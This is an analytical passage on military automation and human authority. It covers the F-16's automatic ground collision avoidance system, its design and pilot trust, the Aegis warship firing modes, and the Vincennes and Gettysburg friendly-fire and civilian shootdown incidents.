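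## Automatic ground collision avoidance

Unlike ALIAS, which flies a helicopter where its pilot tells it to go, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes the controls without being asked. The US Air Force has been equipping F-16 fighters with it since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto-GCAS rolls it upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The test pilots whom Hicks and Ross interviewed opposed any unannounced movement of the flight controls, even to escape a missile. Auto-GCAS makes such movements, yet many pilots have come to trust it.

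Automatic ground collision avoidance aims to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious, which can happen when a hard turn drains blood from the brain. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities.

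### An F-16 that flew its own attacks

Auto-GCAS grew out of a safety system for the Automated Maneuvering Attack System, which the US armed forces and NASA tested in the 1980s on a heavily modified F-16, the AFTI/F-16. Pilots normally released unguided bombs while flying straight with wings level, which made them easy for gunners to hit. The new attack system could release a bomb during a hard turn close to the ground.

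The papers collected in General Dynamics' *AFTI/F-16 Automated Maneuvering Attack System Test Reports/Special Technologies and Outlook* (1986) describe how pilot and computer shared the attack. The pilot found the target, switched on the coupled autopilot and pressed a button to consent to the bomb's release. The autopilot then flew a turn of up to 5 g (five times normal weight), and the computer released the bomb once its predicted accuracy was good enough. The developers expected that finding targets would probably always depend heavily on the pilot's perception and interpretation.

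The team wanted to fly these attacks 60 metres above the ground, and by mid-1986 had flown complete automatic runs at 150 metres. At such heights a faulty sensor could cause a crash before the pilot could react. Engineers therefore added software that continuously calculated how much height the aircraft would need to recover. If the aircraft was about to drop below a minimum height the pilot had chosen, the software rolled it towards level and pulled up at 5 g.

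The first version was meant to recover as close to the minimum height as possible. Pilots wanted more room, so the engineers added a margin of about one second. In 61 test runs of the revised version, the aircraft went below the minimum twice, once after a pilot's input and once outside the design limits. Neither case was due to the system's own performance. In 90% of the runs flown down to 150 metres, the pilot would have had at least 0.8 seconds to begin a 5 g pull-up by hand, which was the margin the pilots had wanted.

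General Dynamics reported that the pilots trusted the autopilot and collision protection enough to let the aircraft fly the whole attack while they searched for the target. However, the target tracker lost its lock so often that watching it raised their workload to what one of the papers called "an intolerable level". The pilots also disliked turns in which the aircraft slid sideways without banking, because at night the sideways force could make them believe the aircraft was tilted.

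The pilots' confidence in the system applied to a narrow set of conditions. The radar altimeter measured only the distance straight down, so engineers could validate the protection only over nearly flat ground, with slopes under 2%. The reports also came from the organisations developing the system, and the pilots were professional testers.

In February 1986 the team began flying a related system for pilots who had blacked out. It used only the aircraft's height, attitude and speed, while other researchers were looking for a body sensor that could detect unconsciousness. Because the system did not depend on why the pilot had failed to pull up, the same software could help a pilot who was unconscious or merely confused. The current system works on the same principle.

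### Why it took thirty years

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) attributes the delay to both money and technology. Between 1990 and 1992, engineers replaced the radar altimeter's downward view with a digital map, so the software could account for hills ahead. American funds for further development ran out in 1996, and the team turned to Sweden, whose air force often flew low over mountains. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, adds that data storage in the 1980s was too limited for operational aircraft and that the savings from fewer crashes eventually persuaded the Pentagon.

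Pilot opposition was another obstacle. ASASI's 2017 presentation *Distrust of Automation* describes "fierce resistance" from pilots despite the system's potential to save lives.

A study for the Defense Department in 2005 and 2006 found that ground-warning systems, which seemed less intrusive than automatic recovery, had not reduced the rate of ground collisions in fighters. Niedober and colleagues explain that frequent false warnings led pilots to turn the systems off. A disoriented pilot might also misunderstand a correct warning or make the wrong manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot could not respond. The study concluded that the department could meet its target of halving fighter accidents only with automatic recovery.

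### From predicted path to recovery

The system repeats the following steps throughout a flight:

1. Navigation equipment locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map stored on board.
2. Software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began.
3. It extracts a profile of the ground that the aircraft could hit.
4. It compares the path with the profile to calculate how much time remains before a recovery would come too late.
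5. When almost no time remains, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear.

In 1998 a joint American and Swedish team tested a nearly mature version on 29 flights, with more than 350 test manoeuvres. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account of a demonstration flight, describes the recovery. The prediction accounted for fuel burned, the weight and drag of weapons, and computer delays. Five seconds before a recovery, two arrowheads appeared on the pilot's head-up display and began moving toward each other. When they touched, a recorded voice said "Fly-up! Fly-up!" and the aircraft rolled at up to 180 degrees a second. It then pulled up, adding about 4 g each second. Once the flight path was clear of the terrain, the voice said "You got it!"

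The automatic recovery was violent. The test director warned that pilots would bang their heads against the canopy, and on one recovery a data cartridge broke out of its storage case and flew around the cockpit. The engineers accepted the violence because a gentler recovery would have to start earlier, when the pilot might still have the situation under control.

The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot and to avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision came last because the system could itself cause an accident, for example by pulling up unexpectedly next to a tanker. The 1998 version therefore went into standby when the pilot opened the refuelling door or lowered the landing gear. Pilots could also switch the system off, and if it regularly interrupted their work, they might do so and not have it running when they needed it.

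### The last safe moment

To satisfy the second priority, the engineers had to find out when a recovery would annoy a competent pilot. In 1997 they asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, and these ratings helped identify pull-ups that the pilots had started earlier or later than intended.

The 1997 tests showed that time was a better measure of a nuisance recovery than height above the ground, which earlier work had used. An automatic recovery was acceptable if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ground. All errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted path had to fit within that interval.

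An example with round numbers shows how little height this leaves. An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres a second loses 125 metres of height every second. In a 5 g pull-up, gravity cancels roughly 1 g, leaving about 4 g to bend the flight path. If the speed stays constant, the path is part of a circle with this radius:

r = v² ÷ 4g = 250² ÷ (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 metres

The height lost before the aircraft is level is:

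r × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 1,590 × 0.134 ≈ 210 metres

Each second of waiting before the pull-up adds another 125 metres.

| Event | Height above the ground | Time to impact if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Last possible pull-up | 210 m | 1.7 s |
| Earliest automatic recovery that pilots would accept | 400 m | 3.2 s |
| Request for consent, allowing the pilot 4 s to answer | 710 m | 5.7 s |

A real recovery needs more height because the pull-up takes about a second to reach full strength, and an inverted aircraft must first roll upright. In one 30-degree dive in 1998, the system began to recover at about 400 knots, about 230 metres above the minimum height set for the test. At the 5.3 g the aircraft pulled, the same calculation gives about 135 metres for the pull-up itself. The other 95 metres, which the aircraft would descend in a little under one second, cover the time the pull-up takes to build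 and a safety margin. The comparison is rough because the aircraft was diving at a mountainside.

The last row of the table shows the problem with asking the pilot for consent. If a pilot needs four seconds to notice a request, look at the ground, judge the danger and press a button, the request must appear at 710 metres. But a pilot making a normal diving attack may intend to pull up at 400 metres, and would receive the request on every run, about two and a half seconds before starting to pull up. If one such dive in 10,000 would otherwise end in a crash, 9,999 of every 10,000 requests would be unnecessary, even if the system detected every dangerous dive. The rarity of attackers caused the same problem in the earlier radar example.

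If the pilot had only one second to respond, the request would not come until 335 metres, when an alert pilot would already be pulling up. This would remove most of the false alarms, but one second is too short for a disoriented pilot to make a considered choice.

The problem also arises in level flight. An aircraft at 250 metres a second covers a kilometre in four seconds, so a system that had to allow four seconds for an answer would ask the pilot about ridges the pilot already planned to cross. On the 1998 demonstration flight, the test pilot flew about 60 metres above the desert at more than 500 knots, weaving around hills and rolling inverted to follow the far side of ridges, and the system never interrupted. The pilot had removed the arrowheads from the display for this part of the flight to avoid distraction.

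### A veto without a steering wheel

Auto-GCAS overrides the pilot, but the pilot can veto the recovery. In the 1998 version, the pilot did this by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

At first, the test team let pilots override the autopilot at any time with ordinary stick movements, because pilots insisted on final authority. According to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, flight tests and discussions with F-22 pilots changed the team's view. An override of only 0.3 seconds could cause the aircraft to lose hundreds of additional feet of height. The engineers therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery, though the pilot could still pull up harder within the aircraft's limits.

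The pilot can reject the recovery but cannot steer it in another direction. This is sensible because deliberately pressing a switch is good evidence that the pilot is conscious and wants control, whereas a small movement of the stick may come from the same confusion that caused the dive. The veto is a weak check on the software's decision, because a pilot who has lost track of the horizon cannot easily judge whether that decision is right. Safety therefore depends mainly on how well engineers tested the software beforehand.

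### Lives saved and the limits of the count

*F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) reported that the Air Force would begin fielding the system that autumn. Within months, the system made its first save by pulling an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack. *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (The Aviationist, 2016) describes an Air Force film, released that year, of another save. A student pilot blacked out in a turn of up to 8.4 g, and the software recovered the aircraft from a steep dive.

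The Air Force Research Laboratory gives the highest Air Force count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Lockheed Martin makes the F-16, so it has an interest in the number, but its figures are each only one higher. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* also counts 12 F-16s and adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

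Crediting the system with saving a pilot involves a judgement about what the pilot would have done without it, which investigators cannot know for certain. Popular Science describes two cases in which pilots blacked out over a Nevada training range and the system took over at about 800 and 1,200 metres above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The Air Force Safety Center still credited the system with saving them, which is reasonable because it had begun the recovery while they were unconscious.

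The laboratory also estimates that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes this figure as a design goal based on past accidents, so it is not a success rate measured in service. The published totals cannot be used to calculate that rate because they count saves but not crashes that a working system failed to prevent.

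The clearest examples of deaths that automatic ground collision avoidance did not prevent were in aircraft the Air Force had not yet fitted with it. Air Force Magazine reports on F-16 pilots killed in late 2014, when installation had only just begun. The system also goes into standby when the landing gear comes down, so it cannot save a pilot who misjudges the final approach, and it does not prevent engine failures or collisions with other aircraft.

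### How pilots came to trust it

Researchers from the Air Force, NASA and California State University studied the people who built and flew the system. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12 of them. They asked the engineers for the highest level of automation they would accept on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. 80% chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then always informs the person. In a related study, 65% of test pilots also chose level 7. The system is slightly less autonomous than level 7 because pilots can see a recovery coming and cancel it.

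Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where much of the testing took place. The pilots' trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the arrowheads that let them anticipate a recovery, and a manoeuvre that resembled the one they had learned to fly. Once they no longer expected the system to interfere, they became much more willing to accept it.

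These findings support the decision to rank "do not impede" above "avoid collision". They also fit what the British test pilots had told Hicks and Ross about wanting a track record before they trusted a machine. But the interviews were qualitative, and test pilots had an unusual chance to watch the software work hundreds of times. The engineers described a similar change, from "healthy skepticism" to trust as test data accumulated.

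Pilots in ordinary squadrons had less of this experience. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) reports an online survey of 142 of them. Their trust was related to personal characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation in which they used it. A single survey cannot show how trust changes, so Ho, Sadler and colleagues began interviewing F-16 pilots over time. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) reports the first year of those interviews. The move from fierce resistance to general acceptance is well documented, but no survey measured the same pilots' trust before and after the Air Force installed the system.

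Too much trust would also be a problem. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who believed the software would always save them might fly more aggressively and use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they could go. The engineers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. If pilots took more risks, some of the safety benefit would disappear, even if the software worked as intended.

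### The F-35 and collisions in the air

The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the technology moved to the F-35 fighter in 2019. Engineers cannot copy the F-16 software unchanged into another aircraft, because the prediction depends on how quickly that aircraft rolls and climbs. According to Niedober and colleagues, the 1.5-second rule can stay the same because the calculation of the last possible pull-up already includes those differences.

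Avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding terrain. The AFTI/F-16 had an early collision avoidance system for automated gun attacks, which made the fighter break away if it came within about 300 metres of its target while closing fast. The system rolled the aircraft for 0.9 seconds and commanded a 5 g pull for five seconds. General Dynamics noted that the target might manoeuvre unpredictably. Fighter pilots also fly close to each other in formation and in mock combat, so a minimum distance that suits one situation would trigger unwanted manoeuvres in another.

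The programme that prepared Auto-GCAS for production from 2008 to 2010 also worked on an air-collision avoidance system and on one that combined the two. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, published when Auto-GCAS had saved ten aircraft, described the combined system as close to entering service.

### Whether the same reasoning covers weapons release

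Auto-GCAS has an undisputed goal, because almost no pilot wants to hit the ground. The software therefore does not have to infer what the pilot is trying to achieve, as an associate system does. A decision to fire a weapon depends on who the target is, what the rules allow and what the commander wants, and informed people can disagree about each of these. Information about a target is also harder to trust than a terrain map. The map can contain errors, but an enemy may deliberately imitate an airliner or provoke a response.

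The recovery is also brief and largely reversible. An unnecessary one may bruise the pilot, spoil an attack or lift the aircraft into view of enemy radar, but the pilot has control again a few seconds later. Nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong aircraft. Doing nothing is sometimes the right decision when a radar operator is unsure about a track, but in a dive that is about to become fatal it will destroy the aircraft, so the software can hardly make matters worse.

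One reason for automating ground collision avoidance, that the pilot may be unconscious, applies only partly to missile defense. Console operators seldom black out, but an overloaded crew may be just as unable to respond before a missile arrives. That supports automatic fire against incoming missiles, but it does not improve the machine's ability to distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft.

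Putting "do no harm" first would support software that blocks a doubtful shot more readily than software that fires one. A block can be brief and reversible, provided the crew can cancel it and is not under attack at the time. The AFTI/F-16 team made a similar distinction within a single aircraft. The software could steer the aircraft away from the ground without the pilot's approval, but it could not drop a bomb unless the pilot had pressed the consent button.

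## The Aegis warship system, from the Vincennes to the Gettysburg

The captain of a warship with the Aegis combat system can choose whether anyone has to consent to each missile the ship fires, whereas the pilot of the AFTI/F-16 had to consent to every bomb. The US Navy developed Aegis during the Cold War to defend its ships against large numbers of missiles arriving at once, and put it to sea in 1983.

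Aegis has three main parts. The SPY-1 radar steers its beams electronically instead of turning an antenna, so it can follow many aircraft and missiles at once. A set of computers called Command and Decision gives each object a track number and combines the radar data with other information about the object. The Weapons Control System assigns weapons to targets and guides the missiles. The crew runs the system from consoles in the *combat information center*, a windowless room.

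### Modes and doctrine statements

The military analyst Paul Scharre, in *Army of None* (2018), describes four modes in which an Aegis ship can fire its missiles.

| Mode | What Aegis does | What the crew does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Directly controls the engagement | Human in the loop |
| Semi-Auto | Also works out how to hit the target | Decides whether to fire | Action by consent |
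| Auto SM | Also carries out more of the preparation | Must still act to launch the missile | Action by consent |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets preset conditions | Can stop it | Action unless vetoed |

Despite its name, Auto SM still keeps a human in the loop. The preset conditions come from *doctrine statements*, if-then rules that the crew loads into the computers. A rule might cover anything that flies towards the ship from a given direction, below a certain height and above a certain speed, without identifying itself as friendly. A captain can turn on a rule for sea-skimming missiles, which may leave the crew half a minute to react, and still require a person to approve every shot at an aircraft. A key switch can prevent firing in any mode.

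Much of the captain's judgement therefore goes into choosing the rules and deciding when to turn them on. In the two best-known Aegis mistakes, however, people made the decision to fire. The US Army's Patriot missile system, like Aegis, has an automatic mode.

### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), compared the crew's testimony with data the ship's computers had recorded on tape.

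The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off. One of its two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turns threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the combat information center. The Navy had warned the crew that Iran might attack over the 4 July weekend and had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the military. The crew also knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles the year before.

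The table gives local time. Ranges are in nautical miles, each 1.85 kilometres.

| Time | Range | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Taking off | Labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 ft | Began radio warnings |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft | Reported a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
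| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Held fire and aimed a fire-control radar at it |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 ft | Soon afterwards, began reporting that it was descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 ft | Launched two missiles |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The missiles hit |

The Vincennes had a little over seven minutes from first detection to the firing decision. Its captain, Will Rogers, had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds, and spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. His final decision took less than a minute. At 380 knots the Airbus was covering more than six miles a minute, so if he had spent another minute checking, it would have been within four miles of the ship. Iran had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, and an attacker carrying them could already have fired.

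Several people had to act before the ship could fire its missiles. Rogers asked Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded US forces in the area, to agree to the engagement. Less agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. His staff had no usable live data link to the ship and could not check its identification of the aircraft. The officer coordinating air defence then ordered the shot, the missile supervisor asked for and received spoken confirmation of that order, and Rogers turned the firing key. The supervisor then pressed a final button to authorise firing.

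### What Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

The F-14 report came from a mistake with *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a system that sends a radio query to an aircraft and receives a coded reply. Civil and military aircraft both use the type of code called Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The Airbus sent Mode III throughout its flight, and that was the only reply the main computers attached to its track.

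One operator also had a separate IFF display, which showed replies from a chosen area. He selected the Airbus as it left the airfield, but the area did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. It stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. During that time a military aircraft on the ground probably answered the ship's query, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the Vincennes. The operator saw and announced a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Another operator then labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens.

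The error over altitude is harder to explain. Aegis recorded a steady climb, yet a petty officer who coordinated track information kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, and was shouting by the end. Rogers's air warfare adviser passed this on without looking at the small readout on his own console, which would have shown the climb. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show live altitude.

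Fogarty considered whether the petty officer had read out the decreasing range and been understood to mean altitude, or had confused the two himself. Navy medical specialists suggested another explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of one account unconsciously distorts new evidence to fit it. Several of the crew firmly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the Airbus passed through only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

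A change of track number may also have caused confusion. The Vincennes first reported the Airbus to other ships as track 4474, and the number then changed to 4131. When an operator called up 4474 a few minutes later, that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The operator who had made the F-14 report later recalled the Airbus flying at 445 knots, although its speed was about 380. Fogarty ruled out a fault in which two aircraft carry the same number at once. But an officer who typed the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's data, and the tapes did not record what Rogers and his two senior advisers called up on their consoles.

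Some people read the situation correctly. One officer on the Vincennes stood up and told Rogers that the track was a "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members identified the aircraft as an Iranian airliner. They said they had told an officer, but he did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft no threat because of its path, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. However, the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

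The mistakes reached Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first said the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

### Crew, display or situation

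Fogarty blamed nobody in the Navy for negligence. He thought Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, but might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis's own data. But General George Crist, who reviewed Fogarty's report as head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal and issued the air warfare adviser a letter of censure for failing to check it.

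Crowe disagreed, arguing in his review that the altitude was unlikely to have been decisive because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He put most of the blame on Iran for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. He recommended withdrawing the censure, and Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci did so. But Crowe also wanted the displays changed. After seeing a reconstruction, he wrote that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and that the large screens should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

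Others blamed the captain's earlier choices. David Carlson, who had commanded the Sides, argued in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that Rogers had been too aggressive throughout the day. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian territorial waters, although its crew had stated in radio warnings to the Airbus that it was in international waters. If Rogers had kept away from the gunboats, he would have had more attention for the air picture, and perhaps no reason to expect an air attack.

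Crowe's defence is persuasive about the pressure on Rogers, but weaker about the evidence. Much of what made the aircraft seem hostile was also consistent with an airliner. Airliners also left from Bandar Abbas, and this one was heading for Dubai, with the ship close to its route. Its silence meant little, because airliners do not normally listen to the military distress frequency and the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civil one. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. A steady climb was one of the few signs that pointed to an airliner, and Fogarty himself called altitude one of the most useful indicators of peaceful intent.

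Even a correct F-14 identification would have been weak evidence of an attack. In the month before the incident, US ships in the region had challenged 125 Iranian military aircraft, including seven F-14s. The Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on a ship had been in February, by F-4s. But only two of the 150 aircraft challenged that month were airliners, so crews had learned that the aircraft they challenged were almost always military.

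The aircraft's initial label also mattered. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes him making the same argument publicly. Formally, the launch required Rogers's approval. But once the crew had labelled the track "assumed enemy" and set a range for firing, a lack of information favoured firing, as it does when a system acts unless a person vetoes it.

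### TADMUS and a display built around the officer

Fogarty had recommended a study of how stress affects the crews of ships such as Aegis cruisers. The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which developed training and displays. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins and Kowalski, describes the programme's laboratory, where six linked workstations imitated a ship's combat information center, and reports early results from ten teams.

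The researchers first studied how experienced officers judge a track, and found two main processes. In *recognition-primed* decisions, an officer matches the track's behavior to a familiar pattern and chooses the response associated with it. For example, an aircraft that climbs steadily along an air route resembles an airliner. If the signs conflict, the officer uses *explanation-based* reasoning and looks for a story that accounts for all of them, such as a late airliner whose pilot is not listening to the radio. Neither process involves listing every option and calculating which is best, so the researchers did not design the display to work that way.

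Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, reported that existing systems served experienced officers poorly in crowded coastal scenarios, and that the officers sometimes lost track of what was happening. Their prototype added six displays:

- a summary of the selected track
- a plot of its altitude and range over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's
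- a comparison of its behaviour with what was normal for that kind of aircraft
- the evidence for and against its being a threat, with the assumptions each view required
- the actions the ship had planned in advance, set against the track's distance
- a list of the most urgent tracks

The plot most directly addressed what had gone wrong on the Vincennes. A climbing aircraft would have left a rising line on the screen, so an officer would not have had to work out the trend from remembered altitudes or trust somebody's shout. The list of evidence addressed scenario fulfilment by keeping in view the facts that contradicted the expected scenario.

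Eight teams of experienced officers then tried the prototype in simulated scenarios. Each team consisted of a captain and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. The teams also worked with the Navy's current system alone, for comparison. With the prototype, they needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats.

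These results are encouraging, but only eight teams took part, and the people who designed the prototype also tested it. It is also unclear whether more defensive action is an improvement, since the programme began after an unnecessary shot. A display that made officers quicker to act against every suspicious track could improve that score and still endanger airliners. The most relevant measure would compare how often teams fired at harmless aircraft that behaved suspiciously with how often they let real attackers through.

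The prototype mainly organised evidence. It also gave mild advice by ranking the tracks and displaying planned actions, which influenced what an officer would attend to next, but it displayed no instruction to fire and took no action itself. In the four-stage scheme of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, it automated part of the analysis and left the decision to a person. This design suits a case like the Vincennes, where the computers held the correct altitude but the crew did not use it. It would help less if the computers held the wrong data.

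### The Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft as a target but did not fire at it.

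The Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to go through a deep modernisation, which included major upgrades to its air defences, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. It was also facing real attacks. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes a US official as saying that the carrier's group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had launched them after American air strikes.

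The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with large parts blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* details the equipment failures. IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment, sometimes displaying old replies or not matching replies with radar tracks. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also become unreliable. The Gettysburg's radar had reduced coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing on the ship, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was not working properly.

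The fault was much more dangerous because the crew on duty did not know that IFF was failing. The absence of a friendly reply seems to be good evidence of an enemy unless the crew knows to disregard it because IFF is down. Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem had also affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

Poor preparation made things worse. The Gettysburg was responsible for the whole group's air defence, but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's strikes. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the air defence briefing did not reach every unit. Link 16 then failed for about three hours in the evening. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, the carrier's staff reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the group, which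 surprised the Gettysburg's captain. People on the cruiser came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two Super Hornets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew then took them for cruise missiles.

Investigators still held the captain chiefly responsible. They found that he had poor situation awareness and that his team could not help him recover it, but that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the ship. They called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025. Investigators also criticised others up and down the chain of command. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators thought the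 crew had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology and had failed to raise concerns.

The Navy's public explanation put much less weight on the equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training and cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when something looks wrong. Its summary of the shootdown does not mention IFF or Link 16. Training and equipment are hard to separate, because a crew that had worked with the carrier for longer would have had more chances to discover that friendly jets were not appearing correctly.

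### Whether anyone could have stopped the shots

Investigators concluded that watchstanders, the people on duty across the group, had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The best opportunity came before the first launch, when the carrier staff bringing the jets in to land could have told the cruiser where the jets were, and anyone on the Gettysburg could have asked whether the "missiles" were in the carrier's landing pattern. The Navy has published too little of the report for outsiders to judge exactly who knew what.

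Marine Corps Times reports that both shots came between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. by the investigators' clock, so there was very little time after the first launch. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols where the display had earlier indicated a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the group's watch gave no order to cease fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear other calls to cease fire.

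Investigators also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. The admiral would have had to realise what was happening, decide, and get an order to the cruiser in about a minute, over radio channels that were already confused. That was possible, but a plan should not depend on it. The five-minute silence is harder to excuse, because the Gettysburg could have fired at the third aircraft during that time.

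The admiral was effectively a human on the loop, because the captain of the Gettysburg could fire without asking and superiors could intervene if they saw a mistake. On the Vincennes, Rogers had also used what the Navy calls "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own judgement unless the commander objects. In both cases someone had to consent to firing the missile, but much of the human organisation around it relied on vetoes. In such an organisation, an action continues if the supervisor is too busy or confused to object.

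### What human approval added

The two crews made nearly opposite mistakes about their equipment. The Vincennes crew believed each other over the correct altitude and IFF code in Aegis, while the Gettysburg crew believed identification data that were unreliable. A rule that crews should trust the computer more might have saved Flight 655 but would not have saved the Super Hornet. Crews need to know which data are reliable at that moment, and the Gettysburg's crew had no warning that IFF was unreliable.

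Adding approvals helps only if the people giving them check different evidence. In the earlier radar example, a careful operator's check left about 17 true alarms and 10 false ones. A second person who checks equally well, using independent information, would reduce the false alarms to about 2 but also reject about 2 more true ones. If the second person simply accepts the first one's judgment, all 10 false alarms remain. The approvals on the Vincennes were mostly of this kind. Rear Admiral Less, the missile supervisor and Rogers each took part in the approval, but none of them separately checked the altitude or the F-14 report.

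An independent check can be quick. Reading the altitude on a console takes a second or two. Crowe recommended that a senior officer confirm any important report that arrives as the captain is about to fire. A call to the carrier would have taken longer, but it could have provided information that did not depend on the Gettysburg's IFF.

It is unclear whether letting Aegis fire by itself would have been better or worse. A doctrine statement for sea-skimming missiles would not have matched an Airbus climbing through 12,000 feet, so the Vincennes might have held its fire if it had followed that rule alone. A broader rule against unidentified aircraft closing on the ship could have destroyed the Airbus sooner, since Rogers let it pass the 20-mile point where he had said he would fire. The Super Hornets were more likely than the Airbus to match a rule for missiles, because they were coming in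 to land near the Gettysburg without a valid friendly identification.

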